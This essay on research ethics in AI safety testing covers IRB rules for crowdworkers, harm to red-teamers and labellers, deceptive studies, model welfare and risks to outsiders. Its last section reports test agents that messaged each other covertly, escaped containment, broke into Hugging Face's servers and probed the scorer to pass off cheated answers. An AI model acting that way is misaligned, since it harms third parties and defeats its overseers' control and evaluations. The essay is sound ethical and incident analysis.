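IRBs do not have to review studies without human subjects. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual *about whom* a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it. A living individual is also a human subject if the researcher obtains or uses identifiable private information about them.

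*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) examines when the people whom AI researchers hire online for small tasks count as human subjects. The paper distinguishes information *about* a worker from information that merely comes *from* one. In one study, workers wrote truths and lies, and the researchers analysed how deception varied with age and gender, which made the workers subjects. Under the same distinction, someone who labels the parts of speech in a sentence isn't a subject, because the labels are information about the sentence.

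The argument that such labellers are not subjects starts from the fact that researchers often do the same labelling themselves, and the work should be classified the same way whoever does it. Researchers who label their own data are making a tool for producing knowledge later, not experimenting on themselves. If supplying information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one. The labellers are therefore better understood as extra staff.

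IRBs disagree about what counts as human-subjects research. Whittier College's guidance says interviews about things, products or policies may fall outside the definition, while Loyola University's guidance includes almost any published study that interacts with people. Many AI researchers seem not to ask an IRB. Of 703 crowdsourcing papers at three leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020, only 14 mentioned IRB review or an exemption.

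Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. One team can collect data from workers, analyse only what concerns the model, and release everything with the names removed. Another team can then study the workers using that release. Neither project might need review, although a single project doing both would. In one of their examples, crowdworkers tried to draw unsafe replies out of a chatbot, and the researchers sorted human remarks by type of offensive language. Someone could infer from the collected data which workers were inclined to use each type, or were good at using it. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the list of uses that make someone a subject, and having IRBs examine a group of related studies together.

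The symmetry argument is a convincing reading of the rule, but it means that whether work is reviewed doesn't depend on how dangerous it is. A tester who writes racist abuse for a week does the same work whether the researchers analyse the tester or only the model. The argument also gives teams a reason not to ask testers how the work affected them. Asking, as Ganguli and colleagues did in 2022, produces information about the testers and so probably makes them subjects, while a team that doesn't ask may avoid review. Kaushik and colleagues would protect workers who are not subjects through employment law and workplace safety rules. Much of the protection does belong there, although freelancers and employees may not have the same protections.

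### Research outside the rule

According to the Social Security Administration's *To what does this policy apply?*, the Common Rule covers human-subjects research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An AI company that tests its own model with its own money usually falls outside the rule, even if it hires hundreds of people. Institutions can agree to follow the rule anyway. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations*, updated in August 2026, the university may adapt the federal approval criteria for minimal-risk research that has no federal support or regulation.

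The rule also covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company could argue that a test meant only to decide whether to release one product does not qualify. The rule also excludes authorised operational work in support of intelligence, defence or other national security missions from its definition of research, and each agency decides which of its activities that covers. Some of the most dangerous model testing could fall under this exclusion.

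*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when researchers answer the standard ethics questions correctly. The study put 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines to 31 AI systems. To check the automatic scoring, three doctoral-level experts independently assessed the answers to 173 questions. They separated the parts that would work from the parts that wouldn't, then had to use the harmful material to write an action guide of at least 200 words and identify what would stop it working in practice. If every expert did this for all 173, the study produced 519 guides, or more than 100,000 words of hazardous text written by people.

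The experts knew what they would be reading, gave informed consent and could skip any question without penalty. The institution's IRB reviewed the annotation protocol and deemed it exempt. The laboratory is in Shanghai, so the IRB may not have applied the American rule, but a US board could well have reached the same decision. Li and colleagues considered misuse separately and built the questions using only publicly available harmful knowledge. That limit could not apply to the answers, and one of the two things the experts graded was how far an answer went beyond what an attacker could easily find.

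Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed people from the process altogether in *RedRFT*. They trained one model by trial and error to write prompts that make another model produce toxic text, and used automatic classifiers to score the results. They answered "NA" (not applicable) to the question about IRB approval on the checklist for NeurIPS, a major AI conference, because automated red-teaming involves no human subjects.

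The answer about human subjects is correct. In the paper's ethics appendix, the researchers acknowledge that the experiments create harmful content and explain that they kept it in a controlled environment and did not distribute it. The hazard was also slight, since the target model wrote only thirty tokens, or word fragments, at a time. But the answer would have been the same if the attacking model had been searching for nerve-agent recipes.

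### An example: twenty chemists

Suppose a team pays twenty chemists for two days each to draw dangerous answers out of a model and grade them for accuracy. The Common Rule raises these questions in order:

1. **Does the rule cover the project?** It does if a federal grant pays for it. If an AI company pays and has not agreed to follow the rule, the process will usually stop here.
2. **Is it research?** A study of how models fail, meant for publication, is. A private check before a product launch may not be.
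3. **Are the chemists subjects?** If the team uses their grades only to measure the model, they are extra staff on Kaushik's reading, and no IRB needs to see the project. If the team also compares experienced chemists with beginners, or surveys them about stress, they become subjects.
4. **Is the study exempt?** The chemists agree in advance and the team can remove their names. It then has to show that the work is benign. Technical answers are unlikely to offend a chemist, but two days may not be "brief", and the regulation gives no number of hours. Kaushik and colleagues maintain that an IRB must certify an exemption, although the section listing the exemptions does not name who decides.
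5. **If it is not exempt, is the risk minimal?** Reading and grading text at a desk probably is, for a chemist. If the study also fits the official list, one experienced reviewer can approve it.
6. **If it goes to the full board, does it meet the criteria?** The board would examine the consent form, recruitment and privacy. It could also ask whether ten chemists would be enough.

The team could end up with the same file of accurate answers in every version. The version that asks the chemists about themselves is the most likely to reach a full board, and a board that follows the criteria literally would focus on their discomfort and privacy. Those interests deserve attention, but they are the smaller part of what could go wrong. A company could run the most dangerous version, with an unreleased model and no safeguards, without submitting it for ethics review.

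### Is there an upper limit for consenting adults?

Studies that pose no more than minimal risk get lighter treatment under the Common Rule, which sets no maximum risk for adults who consent. Segal and Wendler (2024) report in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* that research regulations around the world also set no maximum for consenting adults, but that most review committees still consider some risks too high.

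*'Risky Research' Redux* (2021), a philosopher's blog post, argues against any absolute limit on the grounds that public policy should promote the overall good and respect people's choices about their own lives. Both principles favour going ahead if a volunteer understands the risk and the value of the knowledge outweighs it. Robert Steel also opposes absolute limits. According to Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues, he holds that even a study with a very unfavourable balance of risks can treat people acceptably if its goals and its choice of participants are sensitive enough to what those participants care about.

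Supporters of limits disagree about whether to fix them in advance. David Resnik's proposed 1% cap would allow slightly higher risks for research on a compelling problem. Miller and Joffe reject any limit fixed in advance, but they argue that a study's benefits are usually so uncertain that researchers should be cautious about a substantial chance of serious harm. Segal and Wendler place them, along with London, the ethicist who co-wrote the crowdworker paper, among those who think some risks are too high even with consent. Both compare the risks of research with those people take to help others, such as donating an organ or fighting fires. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* (2020) lists further grounds for limits, including researchers' special duties towards participants and equal concern for everyone's basic interests.

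Many people defend limits on risk as a way to protect public trust. Segal and Wendler object that the same risk would then become acceptable if the trial stayed secret, or if a war distracted the public. They base the limit on consent instead. Consenting means waiving a right against someone, and some rights can't be waived. People can't, for example, make it permissible for someone else to enslave them or play Russian roulette with their life. One explanation is that people make mistakes, so they are better off without the power to waive these rights, which would rarely help them and could ruin them. Another is that accepting such a waiver would fail to respect the person who offered it.

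In their test case, ten volunteers each face a 50% chance of death for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. They assume that the benefit could still outweigh the five expected deaths if enough patients stood to gain. In practice, hardly any committee could be confident of that, so it could reject the trial on Miller and Joffe's point about uncertainty, without any theory of consent. The theory matters only when the benefit is enormous and nearly certain, which is rare.

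It also gives little help with ordinary cases. Segal and Wendler apply it to kidney biopsies done for research, which have an estimated risk of death between 0.0125% and 0.3%. They find these biopsies acceptable partly because people are allowed to donate a kidney at a risk of 0.03% to 0.06%. The highest estimate for biopsies is five times the highest for donation. They note that the biopsy figures come from people who already had kidney disease, and they leave the exact limit to reasonable, informed people.

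An AI company can't work out from these numbers what it may ask of a tester, because the proposed caps are mostly about death and permanent disability, while the likely injury to a tester is psychological. Comparison with work that society already accepts is more useful. A study that would expose testers to more lasting distress than society accepts for emergency call handlers or police who investigate abuse would need a very good reason, however willing the testers were.

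## Consent of testers, labellers and people who do not know they are in a test

A tester's willingness carries moral weight only if the consent behind it is valid. The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and the Nuremberg Code adds that the subject must be free to stop. That gives four conditions:

- Information: people learn beforehand what the work involves, what it could do to them and what it is for.
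- Understanding: they take this in, which a signature alone doesn't prove.
- Voluntariness: nobody coerces them with a threat or unduly influences them. The Belmont Report notes that an ordinary reward can become undue influence when the person is especially vulnerable.
- Freedom to withdraw: they can stop at any time without penalty.

The conditions matter whether or not the Common Rule treats someone as a human subject, because labelling harmful material can give a labeller nightmares however an IRB classifies the job.

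### What the work does to people

Most of the evidence about injury comes from content moderators, who review posts that users or software have flagged on online platforms. For *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. On questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% above the cut-off for depression. Among the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma, the PTSD figure was 47.8%.

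The same team then compared 19 US moderators with 26 data labellers and technical-support workers who did not expect to see disturbing content. The groups were similar in age, education and income. Five of the 19 moderators passed the questionnaire cut-off for PTSD, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one, and in nobody from the comparison group. Questionnaires therefore seem to overstate the disorder. The interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe, and found them about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. With groups this small, a few people can change such a ratio. (Hazardous drinking went the other way, at 38.5% of the comparison group and 10.5% of the moderators.)

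Earlier surveys of moderators were open to anyone who saw them online, so they may have attracted people the job had hurt. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) instead approached the roughly 200 moderators at one company, and 160 replied. Of these, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 34.6% in the earlier work. Moderators who saw distressing content daily were worse off than those who saw it less often. But half of those who had moved from customer support into moderation said the change had improved their wellbeing. Neither team surveyed people who had already quit, so both may have missed some of the worst cases.

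Red-teamers have been studied much less. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or red-team content, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed did red-teaming, for a median of 15 hours a week, whereas most of the whole group spent 30 to 40 hours a week on content. Average sleep was fair to good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. The interviews revealed that people could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful output, a problem peculiar to red-teaming.

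Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured testers' psychological state before and after a session. They recruited 20 people who had faced the South Korean prejudice that graduates of universities outside Seoul are inferior. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply, and testers became less confident that others valued their group, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a sense that the future might not turn out well. Nobody reported sustained distress afterwards.

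The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase could have come from doing any demanding task on a screen. It does show that testers' enthusiasm is a poor sign that they are safe, because 14 of the 20 said the session was too short. A supervisor who relied on testers to ask for a break would have let most of them carry on.

An honest consent form for full-time work with abusive material could say that about one moderator in four reports marked distress and that diagnosed PTSD appears to be less common. It could also say that the figures for red-teamers are still guesses.

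### Consenting to content that nobody can describe

Labellers don't know what the next passage contains, and red-teamers work with content that doesn't exist until they and the model produce it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people. Some instructions named a single risk and defined it in detail, while others asked for bad behaviour without explaining what would count as harmful. Vagueness can be deliberate. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for risks it has not thought of.

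As in challenge trials, people can give valid consent under uncertainty, but they need to know the limits of what they are accepting. An employer can name the categories of material, describe the worst material previous workers saw, show a mild sample and say which categories are excluded. It can then ask again as the work goes on, since agreeing to read hate speech does not mean agreeing to read about child abuse.

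Kim and colleagues warned of offensive content in their advertisement and screened out seven applicants with a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. They explained the consent form aloud and asked participants to confirm their agreement. Participants could pause or stop and still receive full pay, and one stopped ten minutes early. By contrast, several of the workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed had misjudged the job when they took it. One had expected it to be "really easy". Another suggested asking new workers what they were comfortable with and offering them other assignments.

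Academic labelling projects show that such terms are practical, at least on a small scale. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) hired four temporary workers for eight weeks to label potentially toxic text, at about 20 hours a week and $15 an hour, after obtaining ethics approval and signed consent. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) asked people to label plausibly hateful posts and discuss their own experiences of marginalisation, and it acknowledges that the study imposed this burden on purpose. The researchers capped the length of the conversation, did not press people who gave thin answers on sensitive subjects, and let participants leave at any point.

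### The Sama case

The best-known case of harmful labelling for AI safety involved workers in Kenya. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm, in November 2021. OpenAI wanted labelled examples of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to train a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. About three dozen workers, in three teams, did the labelling.

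The labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set an hourly rate of $12.50. Sama said this rate covered all its costs and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour. Three workers described a quota of 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them more than 1,000 words long. Sama said the quota was 70. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. These four accounts, from a group of three dozen workers, show that the risk was real but not how common such injuries were.

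The workers and Sama also disagreed about counselling. The workers said it was rare and unhelpful because of pressure to be productive, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI had relied on Sama, its contractor, for the conditions that would have made consent valid. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content.

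Pay is the clearest reason to doubt that workers could freely withdraw. The most junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the content was explicit. When the project ended early, most of the team moved to other work and lost the bonus, and some people lost their jobs. If a labeller who asked for gentler work would also have lost the bonus, refusing carried a penalty, intended or not, of 29% of those two payments combined.

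The project ended in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. Sama said it withdrew because OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories during a separate pilot. OpenAI called the request a miscommunication. Four employees said managers had told them the reason was bad publicity about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. One worker recalled telling management that the labelling "was a way to provide for our families".

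Sama gave up all work with sensitive content in 2023, and about 200 moderators in Nairobi lost their jobs. More than 150 moderators who had worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union that May, according to BHRRC, a group that tracks companies' human rights records. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) describes three ongoing lawsuits against Meta, including one by a former Sama moderator who alleges human trafficking and inadequate mental health support. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports litigation against both Meta and Sama. These claims concern moderation for Meta, so rulings on them will not decide what anyone owed the people who labelled text for OpenAI.

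In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies after Meta ended its engagement with the Nairobi office (Citizen Digital, *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, 2026). By November the firm was liquidating and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan workers who still do underpaid AI training and moderation, and who now have a Data Labelers Association to represent them.

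### When the worker needs the job

Having to feed a family doesn't by itself prevent someone from freely consenting to harmful work, though some people think it does. Most people need their jobs, and an offer of work gives a poor person another option without threatening to take anything away. If need alone made consent invalid, employers could hire only people who didn't need the money, and the Sama workers' complaint about losing the project would make no sense.

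The better objection is that consent is weaker evidence when a worker has few alternatives. Taking a job is some evidence that its terms are acceptable if the person had other good offers, but if they had no other offer, it shows only that the job is better than unemployment. An employer therefore can't point to willing applicants as evidence that the risk is reasonable or the pay fair. Someone has to judge the risk and the pay separately, as committees do with the absolute risk of a challenge trial.

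Workers who need the money also find it harder to leave, and an employer can do a good deal about this. It can keep a worker's pay the same, including any bonus, after a move to milder material, and it can drop quotas that penalize workers for taking breaks. A client such as OpenAI can write these terms into the contract and check that the contractor keeps them. Cancelling the work outright protects workers from the content but takes away their income, so Sama's workers had good reason to want the work made safer instead.

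### Which protections have evidence behind them

Reasonable evidence supports reducing how often people see disturbing material. Spence and DeMarco found more distress and secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) with daily exposure. In Gauthier's overseas sample, however, hours per day did not significantly predict PTSD or depression after accounting for other features of the work. Both findings could be right if people benefit greatly from days without such material but little from trimming an hour off each day. This is only a plausible reading, because neither study assigned people to different schedules.

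Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, summarise studies in which blurring and filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without slowing their work. In another study, experienced moderators reported more stress when they were shown cute and awe-inspiring images during breaks. Blurring does little to help text labellers, because they have to read a passage to classify it.

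Savio and colleagues also followed 311 moderators through a resilience programme run by their employer, TaskUs, which also employs the researchers. Over about the first year, average secondary trauma scores barely changed, from 21.1 to 21.2 on a scale of 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly. These results are encouraging, but the study had no control group, the company had screened recruits for psychological suitability, and only 131 people provided data at the last stage. Some of the rest had joined too late to reach that stage, but others may have left because they were struggling.

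The evidence for counselling is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. All the workers in Zhang's survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. Counselling probably does little if the service reports to the employer or if workers must fit sessions around a quota.

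Secrecy may itself harm workers. Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who had discussed their work with fewer people had more severe PTSD symptoms and depression, though the cause could be that unhappy people talk less. Pendse and colleagues note that companies encourage or require red-teamers to keep the weaknesses they find confidential, and that many moderators sign non-disclosure agreements. An employer can protect the details of a jailbreak without forbidding workers to say that the work upset them, and such agreements should at least let people talk freely to a therapist, a doctor and their colleagues.

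One easy measure specific to red-teaming is to give testers a prepared list of prompts. One of Zhang's interviewees found it reassuring to be able to say, "I didn't come up with this". The evidence is a single remark, but the measure addresses the guilt that seems to distinguish red-teaming from moderation. It would suit routine checks better than searches for new weaknesses, which depend on testers inventing their own prompts.

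### When research may deceive people

Some studies fail if the participants know what is happening, so research ethics does not forbid all deception. The Belmont Report, the ethics code of the American Psychological Association and the Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent differ in detail, but they come to roughly this:

1. The study has significant value, and no honest method could answer the question.
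2. The hidden risks are no more than minimal, and researchers do not expect severe distress.
3. The deception does not adversely affect people's rights or welfare.
4. Researchers explain the deception as soon as they can and, under the psychologists' code, let people withdraw their data.

Researchers can also ask people in advance whether they agree to be misled about some details. This preserves much of their choice, since they know they are in a study and that some of what they are told will be false.

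From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them, which the forum's rules prohibited. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To tailor the arguments to some users, the researchers had another model guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

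The volunteer moderators who run the forum learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told users in April 2025. The researchers replied that a person had checked every comment for harm before it was posted, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The subject was important, but their draft's finding that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of ordinary users would also interest anyone running an influence campaign.

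The experiment still fails most of the conditions. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users. That method can't measure how people react when they believe they are arguing with a person, so the researchers had some grounds for saying the experiment was necessary. But they could have recruited volunteers who agreed to debate partners of undisclosed identity, or asked the moderators for permission. Having an invented rape survivor argue with someone who might be a real survivor is hard to class as minimal risk. Profiling people from their old posts affected their privacy, and users learned the truth from the moderators after data collection had finished.

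The university's ethics committee had reviewed the study and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers also falsely told their model that the users had given informed consent. After the complaints, the university issued a formal warning and the team decided not to publish.

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away information. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested whether leading models would write such emails, then tried AI-written ones on 108 older volunteers. About 11% fell for them.

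The case for deception is much stronger when researchers are testing whether fake emails fool people. They can't find out whether an email would have fooled someone if they have already told that person it is fake, and asking people to sort real emails from fake ones measures how careful they are when they are looking for a trick. Volunteers can agree beforehand to receive misleading messages at unannounced times. This may make them more suspicious than usual, so the study would underestimate how often people are fooled, but getting consent is worth that loss of accuracy.

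Hidden risk can be very small if the link leads to a harmless page that explains the test at once and researchers collect no passwords or money. Volunteers may still feel ashamed or lose confidence, which can matter a good deal to an older person already worried about losing independence. Researchers should also check that each volunteer understands the agreement, because the people most vulnerable to fraud may include some with failing memory. A test run this way meets all four conditions, but sending the same emails to strangers would fail at least the third.

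Developers use conversations from people who never volunteered for research. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI selected examples from its customers' real traffic to train a filter. Anthropic's September 2025 privacy policy let users opt out of having their chats used to train its models, but the company could still use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content.

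Reusing people's conversations under a published policy isn't deception in the ordinary sense, but the consent is weak because few people read such policies and fewer would guess that a conversation about suicide might become a training example. A fair test is therefore whether the reuse would qualify for a waiver of consent.

Using attackers' conversations without consent is easy to justify as necessary, because people who try to extract weapons instructions are the most likely to refuse permission, and a classifier trained only on invented attacks could miss real ones. It is harder to show that the risk to users is minimal, because flagging systems make mistakes and also catch novelists, people in crisis and victims describing abuse. If a company removes identifying details, limits who can read the text and deletes it on a schedule, using it to train an internal filter seems acceptable.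 Publishing the conversations does not seem acceptable, because the company then loses control of who reads them. Researchers who want a public dataset can ask users for consent. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts, and collected a million conversations.

### The tested model

Testing might also wrong the model itself. Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*. The ban exempts research, where much of the deliberate mistreatment happens. The model's consent can't make up for this lack of protection,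 because a developer can train a model to agree to anything. The exemption is defensible if safety tests are not "needless", but that reasoning covers only tests that need the cruelty, so researchers have a reason not to run a distressing scenario more often than the test requires.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), he also considers it "very dangerous" to protect model welfare, because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This is a serious objection to teaching models to defend their own interests, but a much weaker one to limiting what researchers do, since a company can adopt such limits without telling the model. Nobody can yet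 show that models suffer, while people clearly can suffer, so possible harm to a model is a reason to avoid pointless tests but not to give up tests that would protect people.

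## Risk to outsiders when tests escape or results are shared

A developer can ask testers and labellers whether they accept a risk, but it can't ask everyone an escaped agent or leaked file might reach. Medical research has also harmed people outside the study. From 1975 the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from men in the Tuskegee study, though none of these relatives had been subjects. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) cites these reparations as formal recognition that researchers have duties to people they do not study.

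### Why research rules overlook outsiders

*Beyond Human Subjects* (Kimmelman, 2012) traces the lack of protection for outsiders to the scandals that prompted the research ethics rules. Those scandals involved scientists mistreating their subjects, so the rules came to treat research as a private arrangement between an investigator and a volunteer, overseen by an ethics committee. Harm to anyone outside that arrangement is what economists call an externality. The commission that wrote the Belmont Report reportedly considered a principle of minimising harm to others, but dropped it to keep the message simple.

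The Common Rule mentions outsiders in one place, where it requires institutions to have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others". A board can therefore learn that a study has hurt an outsider even though none of its main approval criteria required it to consider that danger beforehand. SACHRP wants boards to consider the danger in advance whenever the risk is more than minimal, looking at how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is and how directly the study would cause it.

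*Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* reviewed the other main guidelines and found that some hardly consider outsiders while others protect them more than participants. The bioethicist Seema Shah summed up the American position as "no one is on the hook" in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*.

Even people who want more protection for outsiders usually define the risk narrowly. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the summary of a workshop at the US Office for Human Research Protections, includes Kimmelman's definition, which covers harm that research activities directly cause to identifiable people or groups but excludes harm from the knowledge that research produces. This definition covers the risk that an agent will break out of a test and damage a company's servers, but not the risk from a published file of weapons instructions, which could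 hurt far more people. AI safety research can harm outsiders in both ways, so it needs an ethics for both kinds of harm.

### How much risk may researchers impose?

Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues wrote *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) after serving on a panel that advised NIH about a proposed Zika challenge trial. Volunteers might have passed the virus to sexual partners, fetuses or other contacts, and nobody knew how long they would stay infectious. Earlier challenge trials had usually kept the risk to outsiders close to zero, and the panel recommended the same standard for Zika, which researchers could not meet at the time. The benefit was also in doubt, because the sponsors did not plan to wait for the trial's results. The panel advised NIH not to proceed.

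Holly Fernandez Lynch, a co-author of the paper, later questioned whether "near zero" was too strict. At the OHRP workshop she noted that US rules let researchers enrol some subjects without consent if the risk is no more than minimal. Outsiders have not consented either, so perhaps they should get the same protection and no more. This is the simplest candidate rule, and it treats similar cases the same way. But the cases are not quite alike, because researchers know who their subjects are and can watch for signs of harm, while an outsider may be hurt without anyone connecting the injury to the study.

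A minimal-risk rule can also allow a test that puts a very small risk on each of a very large number of people. If a test gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, a board could reasonably class that risk as part of daily life and approve the test, even though ten deaths would be expected. The philosopher Jonathan Herington made a related criticism at the workshop, arguing that the usual focus on individuals does not suit risks that research spreads across society. The comparison with daily life is also odd for technology companies, because criminals attack them all the time and one more intrusion might count as ordinary. Shah's advice to be especially careful with new or uncommon risks is helpful here, because people can prepare for the dangers they know about.

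The second candidate rule is that the risk must be reasonable given the social value of the research. Fernandez Lynch compared this with negligence law, which lets people impose some risk on others without consent as long as they behave reasonably. A reasonable person would consider what the activity is worth, whether there is a safer way to do it and whether those at risk can protect themselves. David Resnik, who proposed the 1% cap on risk to volunteers, would also ask whether the risk is fairly distributed and whether the estimate rests on good evidence. This rule is more flexible than the first, but the flexibility mostly benefits whoever weighs the risk against the value. An AI company that profits from a test is badly placed to decide that strangers should bear the risk.

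That worry leads to the third candidate, a fair procedure. Shah and colleagues proposed that research funders watch for studies that pose a substantial risk to outsiders who can't protect themselves, where the risks are disputed and the social value depends heavily on circumstances. UW Medicine reported that reviewers from a national pool of ethicists, scientists, clinicians and patient representatives would judge such a study and publish their opinion. The proposal would give someone clear responsibility, but it relies on an outside funder, and a company that pays for its own tests has none. Daniel Hausman, another speaker at the workshop, warned that consulting a community may still leave an individual's view unrepresented.

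All three rules are easier to apply after asking whether outsiders need to face the risk at all. A test in a closed environment does not need to expose anyone outside it, so near zero is a reasonable target for escapes, as it is for laboratory pathogens. Publication is different because it can be hard to reach the people who would benefit from a result without also reaching those who might misuse it, so the benefits have to be weighed against the risk.

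### The escape from OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face is the clearest case so far of a safety test that hurt outsiders. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

That reason justifies leaving out safeguards that block a model's actions, but not ones that only alert a person, which leave the score unchanged. OpenAI could have used its existing monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the monitors did not run on these tests. It estimates that OpenAI's current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate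 may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

There had been warning signs two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in May agents in separate training runs found a way to leave each other messages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time. Agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in two unrelated training tasks before the incident.

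On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages and using a shared service to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued until the agents' activity caused an outage of the service on 4 July. The next day, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, informed the software's developer and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

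The decision to resume is harder to defend than the one on 27 June. By 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a service that helped separate them from the internet. Fixing a known weakness and restarting is normal practice in computer security, and OpenAI did not know about the other flaws the agents would use. But the test measured how well models find unknown flaws, so fixing the known ones gave little assurance that the environment would contain the agents. The Zika panel was similarly uncertain about transmission and treated that as a reason to wait.

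Part of the problem was that the leaders who handled the July outage did not have all the facts and did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen some of that activity in May.

**Harm to other companies.** Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used an account on another service to store material. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four affected accounts on four other services, including two that the agents had only read. The data of OpenAI's own customers was unaffected.

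The intrusion did not even raise the agents' test scores. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, found that about 700 agents took part. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents could already produce the correct answers by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. But the version of the scorer that OpenAI used did not check how the agents had found their answers.

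The design of the test encouraged such persistence. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Some agents stopped, writing that what the others were doing was unethical. A few refusals among hundreds of participants can't serve as a safeguard, but they suggest developers could train models to give up more often.

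Hugging Face detected the attack and began containing it without knowing who was responsible. It announced the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July, nine days after the first agent ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face. It publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

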